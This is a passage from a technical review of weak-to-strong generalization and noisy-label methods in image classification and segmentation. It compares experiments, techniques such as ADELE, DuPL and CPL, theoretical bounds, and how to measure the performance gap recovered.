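Burns and colleagues followed the procedure closely when they used AlexNet to teach students built on DINO. AlexNet labeled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The researchers used 40,000 of these to train linear classifiers on frozen DINO features and the other 10,000 for testing. The larger student, a ViT-B/8 vision transformer, reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and 74.9% for the student's ceiling. It beat AlexNet by more than the ResNet-50 student did (7.6 points against 4.1)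 but finished much further below its ceiling (10.7 points against 3.0). Because DINO learns without labels, the students couldn't have picked up the correct answers in pretraining. ViT-B/8 trained for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and ResNet-50 for 20, and Burns and colleagues don't explain the difference. If these students also overfit to their teacher's errors, the length of training may have affected both results.

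Guo and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments. In the main one, the teacher was a ResNet-50 that classified 80.36% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The student was a larger vision transformer, ViT-B, pretrained without labels by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet's training images. They trained the student on the teacher's soft labels alone and, separately, on the teacher's labels together with ground truth. The table gives these results and those for five pairs of models on CIFAR-100.

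| Data | Teacher → student | Student pretrained? | Teacher | Teacher's labels, plain | Teacher's labels, AdaptConf | Ground truth only | Both, AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 → ViT-B | Yes | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 83.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | No | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 80.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | No | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 78.55 |
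| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | No | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 76.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-50 | No | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 80.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | No | 74.44 | 78.27 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 81.06 |

Trained only on the teacher's labels, the ImageNet student beat its teacher by about 2 points but stayed 1 point below the ceiling. Plain distillation, which trains on the teacher's soft labels with no extra term, produced nearly all of the gain. AdaptConf added 0.19 points, or about 95 of the 50,000 validation images. Guo and colleagues average their CIFAR-100 results over three runs but report no such average for ImageNet, so a difference this small may be due to chance. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the teacher scored about 67.4%. The student scored 71.57% with plain distillation, 71.99% with AdaptConf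 and 75.28% with ground truth.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that the method outperforms fine-tuning the strong model on the whole labeled dataset. That claim rests on the last column of the table, where the student had both the teacher's labels and the ground truth. On ImageNet the gain was 0.33 points (83.86 against 83.53). This is useful to someone who has full labels and wants a slightly better model, but it isn't evidence about a student whose only labels come from a weaker model. Training on the teacher's labels alone did not match training on ground truth in any of the six rows.

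The teacher's labels can lower the accuracy of a student that also trains on ground truth. When MobileNet-V2 taught ResNet-50, adding plain distillation to the ground truth lowered the student's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%. Of the methods tested on this pair, only the two confidence losses raised the student's accuracy. This pair had the largest gap between teacher and student in the table, almost 14 points. Training the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions lowered accuracy for all five CIFAR-100 pairs and on ImageNet.

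Guo and colleagues trained all of the CIFAR-100 students from scratch. These students had no earlier knowledge for the teacher's labels to elicit, yet they beat their teachers by 4 to 8 points on the teachers' labels alone. There are several possible explanations:

- The student's architecture may be better suited to the task, so that it smooths over some of the teacher's errors.
- Soft labels contain more information than the teacher's final answers, which are all that its accuracy measures.
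- The labels may have been more accurate than the teacher's score suggests. The paper describes no held-out images for the teacher to label, so it probably labeled the ones it had trained on.

The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The third also applies to ImageNet, where the student with 82.51% accuracy may have learned from labels that were more than 80.36% correct.

The CIFAR-100 results don't contradict the language-model results of Yao and colleagues. Their theory assumes a task that is too hard to learn from scratch with the available data, whereas a ResNet-50 with no pretraining reaches 80% on CIFAR-100 after training on 50,000 labeled images. When a student can learn the task from scratch, beating the teacher is little evidence that the teacher brought out knowledge the student already had.

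Guo and colleagues also tested AdaptConf on artificial label noise and on few-shot learning, where a model must recognize new classes from a few examples each. With false labels, AdaptConf matched the student's usual accuracy on CIFAR-10 and added 0.4 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-100. In two of the few-shot comparisons, the "weak" teachers reached 65.26% and 66.51% accuracy, above the student's own baseline of 65.08%, so these are cases of ordinary distillation from a better teacher, even though the teachers were smaller networks.

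### CLIP on six styles of image

Li and colleagues observed that students trained with the usual methods ended up about as accurate as their teachers, and they attribute this to overfitting to the weak model. They propose class prototype learning (CPL), which relies more on what CLIP already knows:

1. Use CLIP's text encoder to turn a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector for each class. These vectors are the starting prototypes.
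2. Give each image a score for each class, based on how similar the image's vector is to the prototype.
3. Adjust the prototypes so that the resulting probabilities match the teacher's soft labels. The image encoder stays fixed.

An ordinary linear classifier also has one vector per class, but those vectors usually start from random values, so all its information about a class such as "dog" comes from the teacher's labels. CPL's vectors start from CLIP's existing representation of the word.

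The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle columns, from hard labels to AdaptConf, use a linear classifier on CLIP's features.

| Style | Teacher | Hard labels | Soft labels | Confidence loss | AdaptConf | CPL | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15 | 66.97 | 70.69 | 67.41 | 70.68 | 73.10 | 74.27 |
| Infographics | 31.71 | 30.55 | 35.78 | 18.37 | 33.78 | 46.14 | 50.84 |
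| Paintings | 67.90 | 64.90 | 68.28 | 66.92 | 67.86 | 71.80 | 72.24 |
| Quick drawings | 46.70 | 45.59 | 48.15 | 30.59 | 47.80 | 47.96 | 49.92 |
| Photographs | 85.10 | 82.69 | 83.66 | 84.00 | 83.84 | 85.41 | 85.34 |
| Sketches | 52.26 | 55.28 | 59.88 | 56.79 | 60.18 | 64.01 | 66.64 |
| Average | 58.47 | 57.66 | 61.07 | 54.01 | 60.69 | 64.74 | 66.54 |

The evidence for overfitting is mixed. On clip art, hard labels and the confidence loss left the student within 0.3 points of its teacher's accuracy, but soft labels alone took it about halfway to the ceiling. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the student copied the teacher, since two models can both be right 67% of the time and make different mistakes. The better test is how often the student repeats the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of them on the tasks they studied.

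The headline gain of 3.67 points is CPL's lead over the next-best method, not over the teacher. CPL beat the teacher by 6.3 points on average, but the size of the gain varied a great deal between styles:

- On infographics it was 14.4 points and on sketches 11.8. The teachers there were poor, and CLIP's ceiling was far above them.
- On quick drawings, which are doodles from an online game, it was only 1.3 points, and plain soft labels did slightly better than CPL. Li and colleagues attribute this to how little the doodles resemble the images CLIP trained on.
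- On photographs it was 0.3 points. The teacher was already within 0.24 points of the ceiling, so it barely counts as a weak labeler, and every method except CPL made the student worse than the teacher.

The confidence loss scored 13 points below the teacher on infographics and 16 points below it on quick drawings. The loss reinforces the student's own predictions, which were probably often wrong on those two styles. AdaptConf avoided this, probably because it never gives the student's prediction more than half the weight. But it didn't beat plain soft labels on average, and its advantage over plain distillation in the experiments of Guo and colleagues was also small. Soft labels without any extra term are therefore a sensible first choice for images.

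A further experiment on clip art used five teachers with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%. The student trained with CPL scored between 71.8% and 72.5% with all five. With a linear classifier and soft labels, the student's score rose with the teacher's, from 65.9% to 71.5%. (The CPL row is labeled "BLIP", another vision-language model, although the ceiling is the one for CLIP.) Since a much better teacher hardly changed the CPL student's score, most of that student's accuracy must come from another source, most likely the class names that CPL starts with.

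The DomainNet results don't include CLIP's accuracy using only the class names, before it was trained on the teacher's labels, so we can't tell how much those labels contributed. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues did make this comparison and found that some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

On OfficeHome, a smaller collection of pictures of everyday objects, CPL averaged 75.4%, compared with 73.2% for the best alternative. On its clip-art images, the student trained on weak labels scored 67.0%, higher than the 65.3% scored by the student trained on ground truth. The ceiling is therefore an estimate from one training run, and a student can exceed it.

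### Weak teachers alongside ground truth

Two vision papers from 2026 use weak teachers but also train on ground truth, so they don't test whether weak labels alone are enough. Their setups resemble the one in the last column of Guo and colleagues' results table.

Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, use a weaker teacher to speed up training. The student learns from ground truth throughout and, at the beginning, also from the teacher's soft labels. It stops using the soft labels once it has matched or beaten the teacher in two validation checks in a row. This prevents the weak teacher's labels from hindering the student once the student is better.

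A ResNet-50 student with a ResNet-18 teacher reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet in fewer epochs than without one. The speedup was 1.6, 2.9 or 4.8 times, depending on the optimizer. But ResNet-50 ends at about 77%, so total training time may fall by much less. Across all the classification experiments, the student's best accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.6 points. Teachers up to about 15% weaker than the student worked best. The gains were smaller on object detection, where the student reached a low target 1.3 to 1.7 times faster on a 5,000-image subset of COCO.

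*Permute-then-Adapt* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind CPL, uses a small CLIP model to correct a flaw in how larger ones are trained. CLIP learns to match each image with its own caption and treats every other caption in the batch as wrong. If two photographs both show a dog on a sofa, each caption fits both images, but training penalizes the larger model for matching either image with the other's caption. In this method, the small model scores every combination of image and caption, and the highest-scoring ones are added to the larger model's training as extra matches.

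To choose a cutoff, the researchers shuffle the captions at random and score the resulting pairs with the small model. If the chosen error level is 1%, the cutoff is the score that only 1% of the random pairs exceed. The cutoff therefore adapts to the data. On photographs of cars, where all the captions are similar, a fixed cutoff that worked for everyday photographs let through 12 times as many random pairs.

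However, the 1% is a share of all pairs, not the share of added matches that are wrong. A batch of 500 images contains 249,500 combinations of an image with another image's caption, so a 1% level adds roughly 2,500 matches whether the batch contains 200 real matches or 5,000. According to the paper, the method doesn't guarantee that the added pairs really match.

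## Which techniques carry over between the two problems

Pseudo-masks and a small classifier's labels both contain errors that a student model can learn along with the task. Researchers in both fields have developed methods to prevent this. Many of these methods look interchangeable, but whether one carries over to the other problem depends on what it assumes about the labels or the output.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

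A network that trains on partly wrong labels tends to fit the correct ones first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations*, showed that this also happens in segmentation. On the pixels whose labels were wrong, the overlap between the network's predictions and the ground truth rose early in training and then fell, while the overlap with the wrong labels kept rising. If the pseudo-masks left out a dog's body, for example, the network marked the body at first and later stopped marking it.

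Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with weak teachers, but they needed ground truth to find the best moment to stop. Segmentation adds a complication, because different classes reach the turning point at different times. The method of Liu and colleagues, called ADELE, therefore tracks each class separately. It doesn't end training at the turning point but starts to correct the labels:

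1. During training, measure the IoU between the network's predictions and the noisy labels for each class. This requires no ground truth.
2. Fit a curve to these values, where t is training time and a, b and c are constants for the class: $f(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-b t^c})$.
3. Wait until the slope of the curve has changed by more than 90% from its value at t = 1, which in practice means that learning has slowed sharply.
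4. From then on, in every image that contains the class, relabel each pixel to which the network gives that class a probability of at least 0.8.

If c = 1, the slope at epoch t is e^(−b(t−1)) times the slope at epoch 1, so correction starts once t exceeds 1 + 2.3/b. That is at about epoch 5.6 for a class with b = 0.5, and about epoch 24 for a slower one with b = 0.1. The constant a cancels out, so the level at which the curve flattens doesn't affect the timing.

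Liu and colleagues first tested ADELE on outlining four organs in CT scans. They randomly shrank or enlarged the outlines in the training masks, which lowered the masks' mIoU against the ground truth to 60. An ordinary network scored 59.1 at the end of training, and early stopping with a clean validation set raised this to 62.6. ADELE scored 70.8 at the end of training and 71.1 at its best point, so the stopping time hardly mattered. Correcting all classes at the same time gave only 40.7.

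They then applied ADELE to PASCAL VOC pseudo-masks that a method called SEAM had made from tags. The final network's mIoU rose from 64.5 to 69.3, but only part of this gain came from label correction. ADELE also trains the network to make the same predictions on enlarged and reduced copies of an image, and this alone raised mIoU to 66.7. Label correction added the other 2.6 points. Without the training on resized copies, it added only 1.1 points.

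The gains also varied a lot by class. The score for boats rose from 40.4 to 67.1, while bicycles stayed at about 33 and chairs fell from 29.1 to 26.6. The bicycle pseudo-masks covered the gaps as well as the bicycle, and some chair pseudo-masks labeled the chair as a sofa. Liu and colleagues suggest that when errors are this consistent, the network may never go through the early phase in which it does better than its labels.

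The main reason to doubt that ADELE would work with a weak teacher is that the student can learn the teacher's systematic errors from the start. For example, a small classifier that mistakes most chairs for sofas gives the student a consistent pattern to learn. ADELE's trigger would still be easy to compute, since it needs only the student's agreement with the teacher on each class. ADELE would probably help most where the teacher's errors are irregular, but the student is also most likely to overcome those errors without help.

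### Self-training and bootstrapped labels

Step 4 of ADELE is a form of self-training, in which a model's own predictions become its training labels. Suppose a pseudo-mask labels a pixel as background, but the network predicts dog with probability 0.85 and background with probability 0.15. The loss on that pixel is −ln 0.15 = 1.90, which pushes the network towards background. After ADELE changes the label to dog, the loss is −ln 0.85 = 0.16, which pushes the network slightly towards dog.

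Bootstrapping, a technique from the literature on noisy labels, trains a model on a mix of the given label and the model's own prediction. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used in weak-to-strong generalization is a form of bootstrapping.

Both versions assume that, where they change a label, the student is right more often than the label. A student's early predictions are poor, so the timing of correction matters. On the CT scans, ADELE scored 71.7 with the 90% threshold and 57.5 with a 50% threshold, which starts correction sooner. Burns and colleagues phased in the student's predictions for the same reason. But good timing doesn't help a student that is poor at the task. CLIP trained with the confidence loss remained far below its teacher on infographics and quick drawings.

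Burns and colleagues use "bootstrapping" differently, for a chain in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the strongest student. This keeps the gap between teacher and student small at every step, and it helped on their chess puzzles. The repeated refinement of tag-only detectors looks similar because each classifier learns from the one before, but each round still gives labels only to classes in the image's tags. A chain of language models has no such outside information to correct an error once it has been passed on.

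### Filtering by confidence

Another option is to train only on the labels that seem reliable. This turns inaccurate supervision into incomplete supervision, which helps if confidence predicts correctness well and the student can learn to handle the discarded cases from the remaining ones.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Response Scaling for Pseudo-mask Noise Mitigation*, found that many wrong pixels in pseudo-masks have high confidence. Their method, URN, therefore tests how easily each pixel's label changes. It raises the probabilities for one class to several different powers, which widens or narrows the region the class covers, then applies a CRF and checks whether the pixel's label stays the same.

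For example, suppose a pixel has 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for background. Raising the cat value to the power of 4 gives 0.13, so the label changes to background. Raising it to the power of 0.25 gives 0.88, so the label remains cat. The pixel counts as uncertain because its label depends on the power. A pixel with 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for background stays cat even at a power of 6, which gives 0.74.

In this two-class example, the outcome before the CRF depends only on the original probability. Any further information must come from the CRF, which uses the colors of the surrounding pixels.

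The results on VOC also show that it is better to keep uncertain pixels than to discard them:

| Treatment of uncertain pixels | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Same weight as the rest | 70.0 |
| Discarded | 70.2 |
| Weight of 0.05 | 71.2 |
| Every pixel weighted by the network's probability instead | 70.5 |

Discarding unreliable pseudo-labels probably gains so little because the network then doesn't learn where objects end. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *DuPL* that these labels are often at object boundaries, in the background and on the less recognizable parts of objects.

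With a weak labeler, we can filter by the teacher's confidence or the student's, but either may be unreliable. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the more closely a student copies its teacher, the closer its calibration error (the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) must be to the teacher's. On a two-class task, if the average divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions is 0.01, their calibration errors differ by at most about 10 percentage points. An overconfident teacher therefore tends to produce an overconfident student. In the paper's experiments with language models, larger models also tended to be worse calibrated.

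Filtering also tends to remove the examples that matter most in weak-to-strong generalization. A small model is least confident on difficult examples, so the student trains mostly on easy ones. This may still work, because a strong student may already be able to handle the difficult ones.

### Two students that check each other

Self-training can reinforce its own errors, a problem called confirmation bias. This is a particular risk in single-stage methods, where one network produces both the class activation maps and the segmentation. A wrong map changes the network's features, which then make the next map worse.

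DuPL trains two networks with separate weights. The pseudo-labels from each network's maps train the other network to segment, so neither learns directly from its own mistakes. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, so a further loss pushes their features apart:

$$-\ln\big(1 - \cos(f_1, f_2)\big)$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' features for the same image, and cos is their cosine similarity. The loss is 0 when the features are unrelated (a similarity of 0) and 2.3 when the similarity is 0.9.

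Wu and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the effect on VOC, without a CRF:

| Components | mIoU of the maps | mIoU of the segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Two networks | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| + Loss that pushes the features apart | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| + Threshold that falls during training, so more pixels count | 69.2 | 66.7 |
| + Filter for pixels with unusually high loss | 71.6 | 68.2 |
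| + Consistent predictions on altered images, for the filtered pixels | 73.5 | 69.9 |

The two networks and the loss that separates them account for only 1.8 of the 7.6 points gained in segmentation, but the later components depend on good maps. When Wu and colleagues removed the separating loss from the complete method, the segmentation score fell from 72.2 to 68.9 (both with a CRF).

The filter for high-loss pixels relies on the same early phase as ADELE. The assumption is that a network fits correct labels first, so a pixel that still has a high loss probably has a wrong label. The filter must therefore start at the right time. Starting at 8,000 training steps gave 72.2, while starting at 12,000 gave 69.4, probably because the network had already learned many of the wrong labels.

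Wu and colleagues tested the two-student method only with image tags. With a weak labeler, both students would learn from the same teacher and could copy the same errors. Suppose each student is wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%, so comparing them reveals 90% of each student's mistakes. If both copied the same 8 percentage points of errors from the teacher, comparing them reveals at most 20% of each student's mistakes. Using two teachers with different training data or architectures would probably help more than using two students.

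### What a reliable tag can rule out

If the tags for a photograph are complete and list only "horse" and "person", none of its pixels can be cow. Suppose the network gives a pixel on the horse's flank 0.5 for cow, 0.4 for horse and 0.1 for person. Setting cow to zero and rescaling the others gives 0.8 for horse and 0.2 for person, which corrects the pixel's predicted label from cow to horse.

For an average VOC image, complete tags rule out about 18 of the 20 object classes at every pixel. They work equally well throughout training, because however far a pseudo-mask drifts over repeated rewrites, a method can still use the tags to remove every cow label from an image without cows. ADELE uses a safeguard of this kind in step 4, where it relabels pixels as a class only in images that contain that class.

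The veto can't distinguish between horse, person and background, which are all possible in this photograph, or show where the horse ends. It also applies only to training images, because new photographs have no tags. As in multiple-instance learning, a wrongly missing tag causes errors, because without the cow tag the veto removes every correct cow pixel.

A weak labeler's output contains no fact of this kind, so using it as a veto would force the student to copy it. A softer option is to restrict the student to the labeler's five most likely classes. But if the true class is outside those five on 2% of images, the student will get those images wrong, and they are likely to be difficult ones, where a stronger student would have been most useful.

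Self-training, filtering and paired students can all drift. The main difference between the two problems is that coarse labels limit how far, because the original tag, box or scribble stays fixed. A weak labeler provides no such limit, so it has to come from another source, such as a small set of ground-truth labels or, for code, a failed test.

### Edges, smoothness and consistency

Smoothness helps with masks because a mask contains many predictions about one image, and neighboring pixels usually belong to the same class. For example, suppose nine neighboring pixels all belong to a dog and each has a 20% chance of a wrong label. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the pseudo-mask leaves out the whole patch, all nine labels are wrong and the vote can't correct them. Edges in the image add evidence that doesn't depend on who made the labels.

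If a small classifier labels a whole photograph "cat", there are no neighboring predictions in the image to compare with that label, and no edge shows where "cat" should change to "dog". The closest substitute is to compare different photographs, assuming that similar ones have the same class. Unlike a color edge, which can be measured directly, similarity between photographs has to come from a model's features. If the model represents cats and small dogs in much the same way, smoothing labels across similar photographs will spread errors between them.

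Whether smoothness carries over depends on the output, not on the kind of label. For example, using a small segmentation model to label images for a larger one would be weak-to-strong generalization, but a CRF or SAM's outlines could still improve the masks.

Training a model to make consistent predictions when an image is altered works for both kinds of output. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone enlarges it or changes its colors. ADELE applies this to enlarged and reduced copies of an image, and DuPL applies it to the pixels it has filtered out. The technique makes a student's predictions more stable but can't show that they are right, since a student can consistently label a chair as a sofa.

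### Why a student can beat its labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when a student improves on its teacher without any ground truth. It separates two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student gets examples right that the teacher labeled wrongly. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples the teacher didn't label.

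Their explanation of pseudolabel correction relies on neighbors, meaning similar examples, such as two versions of the same sentence. Suppose the teacher wrongly labels one photograph of a dog as "cat" but correctly labels three very similar photographs. If the student gives similar photographs the same label, it can copy the mistake only by getting the other three wrong. Training on the teacher's labels favors "dog" for all four, because that contradicts one of the teacher's labels instead of three. If the student can label the photographs separately, training doesn't push it to correct the mistake.

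For each class, Lang and colleagues prove a bound that we can write as

$$\text{student error} \;\le\; m + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

Here m is how often the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, α is the teacher's error rate, and ρ is the share of examples that the student labels differently from some of their neighbors. The constant c measures a property called expansion. Any large enough group containing a share p of the correctly labeled examples must neighbor more than a share c × p of the wrongly labeled ones. The theorem requires α to be below one half and m and ρ to be fairly small.

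The theory was tested on film reviews. The teacher was a simple rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible" and negative if it used "horrible" more often. Otherwise it gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's features.

| True class | Teacher's error (α) | Disagreement (m) | Expansion (c) | Bound if ρ = 0 | Student's error |
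|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.848 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.497 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the bound is 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272) = 0.09, which is below the teacher's error, and the student improved on its teacher. Lang and colleagues also compute a tighter bound of 0.05 for this class. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student did slightly worse than its teacher. The errors are the worst of five training runs. On reviews that the rule didn't label, the student's error was 0.16 for one class and 0.29 for the other, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

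A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly by giving weight to just "incredible" and "horrible". It would correct none of the rule's mistakes and would have to guess on reviews that contain neither word. Whether a student improves therefore depends on its features and training as well as on the labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simpler result:

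$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \text{teacher error} - \text{student–teacher disagreement}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. This depends on four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and all three quantities are average squared differences.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. This is true if only a final linear layer trains.
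- The student can represent the correct answer exactly.
- The student finds the function in its set that is closest to the teacher.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function in the student's set that is nearest to the teacher's. Because the set is convex and contains the true function, the student ends up at least as close to the truth as the teacher, and any part of the teacher's function it fails to copy is therefore error. If the set contains every linear function of the student's features, the bound is exact and the student's error is 0.07.

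The 0.03 must be the disagreement that remains after the student has matched the teacher as closely as it can. The guarantee doesn't cover a student that disagrees more because it stopped training early. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that only approximately meet the last two assumptions, but it adds error terms that can be large. In one of their tests on predicting properties of molecules, teacher error minus disagreement was −0.89, although the student's true error was 1.39.

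The result also does not hold for classification, as Charikar and colleagues point out. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of images and its student disagrees with it on 3%. If the student is right every time they disagree, its error is 7%. If the teacher is right every time, the student's error is 13%. Yao and colleagues prove that in classification the student's error can be above or below the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A large gain is therefore possible only with substantial disagreement.

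### Do the theories apply to pixels?

Neither theory has been tested on masks. Lang and colleagues tested theirs on film reviews, and Charikar and colleagues tested theirs on artificial functions, molecules and scores for pieces of writing. We can still check their assumptions by treating each pixel and its surroundings as one example.

The result of Charikar and colleagues involves only averages, so it doesn't matter in principle that wrong pixels occur in clusters. But segmentation networks usually train all their layers and use cross-entropy, and the result covers neither practice. Even if a network met the result's conditions on both, the gain could be zero. If every pseudo-mask leaves out the dog's legs and the student can represent "dog without legs", the student will match the teacher exactly, so there will be no disagreement and no improvement. The finite-sample version also assumes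 independent examples. Pixels in one photograph aren't independent, so a hundred thousand of them provide much less evidence than one pixel from each of a hundred thousand images.

To apply the theory of Lang and colleagues, we have to decide what counts as a neighbor. If it means an adjacent pixel, the result depends on where the errors are. Suppose an object is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and the pseudo-mask is one pixel too small on every side. Then 76 pixels are wrong, and every one of them touches a correctly labeled pixel of the object. If a pseudo-mask instead leaves out a leg 4 pixels wide and 19 long, 76 pixels are again wrong, but only the 4 at the top of the leg touch a correctly labeled pixel of the object.

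Adjacent pixels are a poor choice of neighbor at object boundaries, even though using them makes boundary errors seem easier to correct than missing parts. The theory assumes that the student gives neighbors the same label, but even a perfect mask changes class at a boundary.

Pixels that show the same thing in other photographs are a better choice of neighbors. A dog's leg in one image then has dogs' legs in other images as neighbors, and the student can correct a pseudo-mask that leaves out the leg if most of the others include legs. This fits Liu and colleagues' results on VOC, where networks at first marked parts of objects that the pseudo-masks had missed but didn't correct chairs consistently labeled as sofas.

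It also fits their results on CT scans. When they damaged the masks so badly that the mIoU against the ground truth was only 28, a network trained without ADELE still scored 41.6 on test images. The damage enlarged some outlines and shrank others at random, so the errors partly averaged out over many images. If a weak segmentation model always drew its outlines too tight, the errors in the student's training masks would not average out.

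### Techniques by type of label

In the table, "pseudo-masks" means masks made from tags, boxes or scribbles that are still available during training. The techniques in the pseudo-mask column also apply when a weak model makes the masks and reliable tags are available.

| Technique | What has to be true | Pseudo-masks from coarse labels | Whole-image labels from a weak labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
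| Early stopping | The student learns correct labels before wrong ones | Helps, but one stopping time doesn't suit all classes | Helps, but finding the best moment takes ground truth |
| Correction by class (ADELE) | As above, and the slowdown is visible for each class | Added 1.1 to 2.6 points on VOC; failed on consistent errors | Possible to compute, but consistent errors are likely |
| Self-training and bootstrapped labels | The student is right more often than the labels it replaces | Works after a good start, with tags as a limit | Works for strong students; can end up below the teacher |
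| Confidence filtering | Confidence is a good guide to correctness | Reducing a pixel's weight beats discarding it | Depends on calibration; removes difficult examples |
| Two students (DuPL) | The students make different mistakes | Helps, mainly together with other components | Doubtful, since both learn the same teacher's errors |
| Veto by tags | The tags are true and complete | Works throughout training | No equivalent without an outside source of truth |
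| Edges and smoothness | Neighboring outputs usually agree | Helps with scattered errors and boundaries | No equivalent within an image |
| Consistency on altered images | The alteration doesn't change the correct answer | Helps | Should carry over, but doesn't correct consistent errors |

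## Measuring whether the student beat its supervision

A student's score alone doesn't show whether it beat its supervision. You also need three other scores, all measured on the same test images with ground truth. Planning for them before training helps because they affect how you split the data. For example, the teacher has to label images it hasn't trained on, and the few clean labels have to stay separate from the weak ones.

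| Score | How to get it | What you can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Run the teacher, or the process that makes the pseudo-masks, on the test images | Whether the student improved on its labels |
| Clean labels only | Train the same student on just the ground truth you have, including any you would use for tuning | Whether the weak labels helped at all |
| Ceiling | Train the same student on ground truth for every training image | How much better labels would have helped |

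In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, a MobileNet-V2 teacher scored 66.85 on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 student trained on its labels scored 74.67, and the same network trained on ground truth scored 80.43. The student beat its teacher by 7.8 points, but correct labels would have added another 5.8. We need the teacher's score to see the gain and the ground-truth score to see the shortfall.

The ceiling also has to come from the same student. Guo and colleagues trained a different network, VGG13, on the same ground truth, and it reached 75.26. Using that number as the ceiling would raise the ResNet-50 student's performance gap recovered (PGR) from 58% to 93%, so the student would seem to have almost matched full supervision.

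### Share of the ceiling and PGR

Segmentation papers often report a student's score as a share of the fully supervised score. Weak-to-strong papers usually report PGR, which divides the student's gain over the teacher by the gain that ground truth would have given. The two can look very different for the same student, as in these two experiments by Guo and colleagues:

| | ResNet-50 → ViT-B, ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
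|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80.36 | 66.85 |
| Student | 82.51 | 74.67 |
| Ceiling | 83.53 | 80.43 |
| Teacher's share of the ceiling | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| Student's share of the ceiling | 98.8% | 92.8% |
| PGR | 68% | 58% |

For ImageNet, the PGR is

$$\frac{82.51 - 80.36}{83.53 - 80.36} = \frac{2.15}{3.17} = 68\%$$

The student reached 98.8% of the ceiling, but a student that simply copied its teacher would have reached 96.2%. The PGR of 68% shows that about a third of the possible improvement is missing. The share of the ceiling is still useful for deciding whether a model is good enough to use, since the ImageNet student is only 1 point worse than one trained on ground truth. However, it is a poor measure of how well a method overcomes label errors.

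PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher is close to the ceiling, because the formula divides by the gap between them. On ImageNet, AdaptConf's advantage of 0.19 points over plain distillation becomes 6 points of PGR (68% against 62%). In the DomainNet experiments with CLIP, the gap for photographs was only 0.24 points, and the student trained on soft labels scored 1.44 points below its teacher, which gives a PGR of −600%. The student's PGR was between 9% and 53% on the other five styles of image, but the average over all six is −70%. The median (33%) and the PGR calculated from the average scores (32%) are better summaries.

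The formula is also misleading when the teacher is better than the ceiling, which can easily happen with pseudo-masks. The fine-tuned SAM of Colamonaco and colleagues made masks with an mIoU of 94.5 from boxes and scribbles. A DeepLabV2 network trained on them scored 79.7, against 77.7 for the same kind of network trained on full masks. If we ignore that the 94.5 comes from different images, the PGR is (79.7 − 94.5) / (77.7 − 94.5) = 88%. A PGR of 88% would normally mean that the student fell just short of its ceiling, but this student scored above it. Anyone who reports a PGR should also give the three scores used to calculate it.

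### Comparing pseudo-masks with a network

To calculate a PGR for segmentation, we need a score for the pseudo-masks. Papers usually give the pseudo-masks' mIoU on the training images and the final network's mIoU on the validation images. These two numbers aren't directly comparable, for three reasons:

- One set of images may be harder than the other.
- The process that makes the pseudo-masks gets the tags, boxes or scribbles for each image, while the network gets only the image. Tags keep absent classes out of the pseudo-masks, but the network can still predict them.
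- The classifier behind the heat maps has usually trained on the same images that the pseudo-masks label.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Pixel-Level Label Noise*, report both numbers for six versions of their pseudo-masks on PASCAL VOC. They had full masks for 1,464 training images and tags for about 9,000 more. To make pseudo-masks from the tags, they divided each image into superpixels, corrected the labels of whole superpixels, and in some versions then applied a CRF.

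| Superpixels per image | CRF | Pseudo-masks, training images | Network, validation images |
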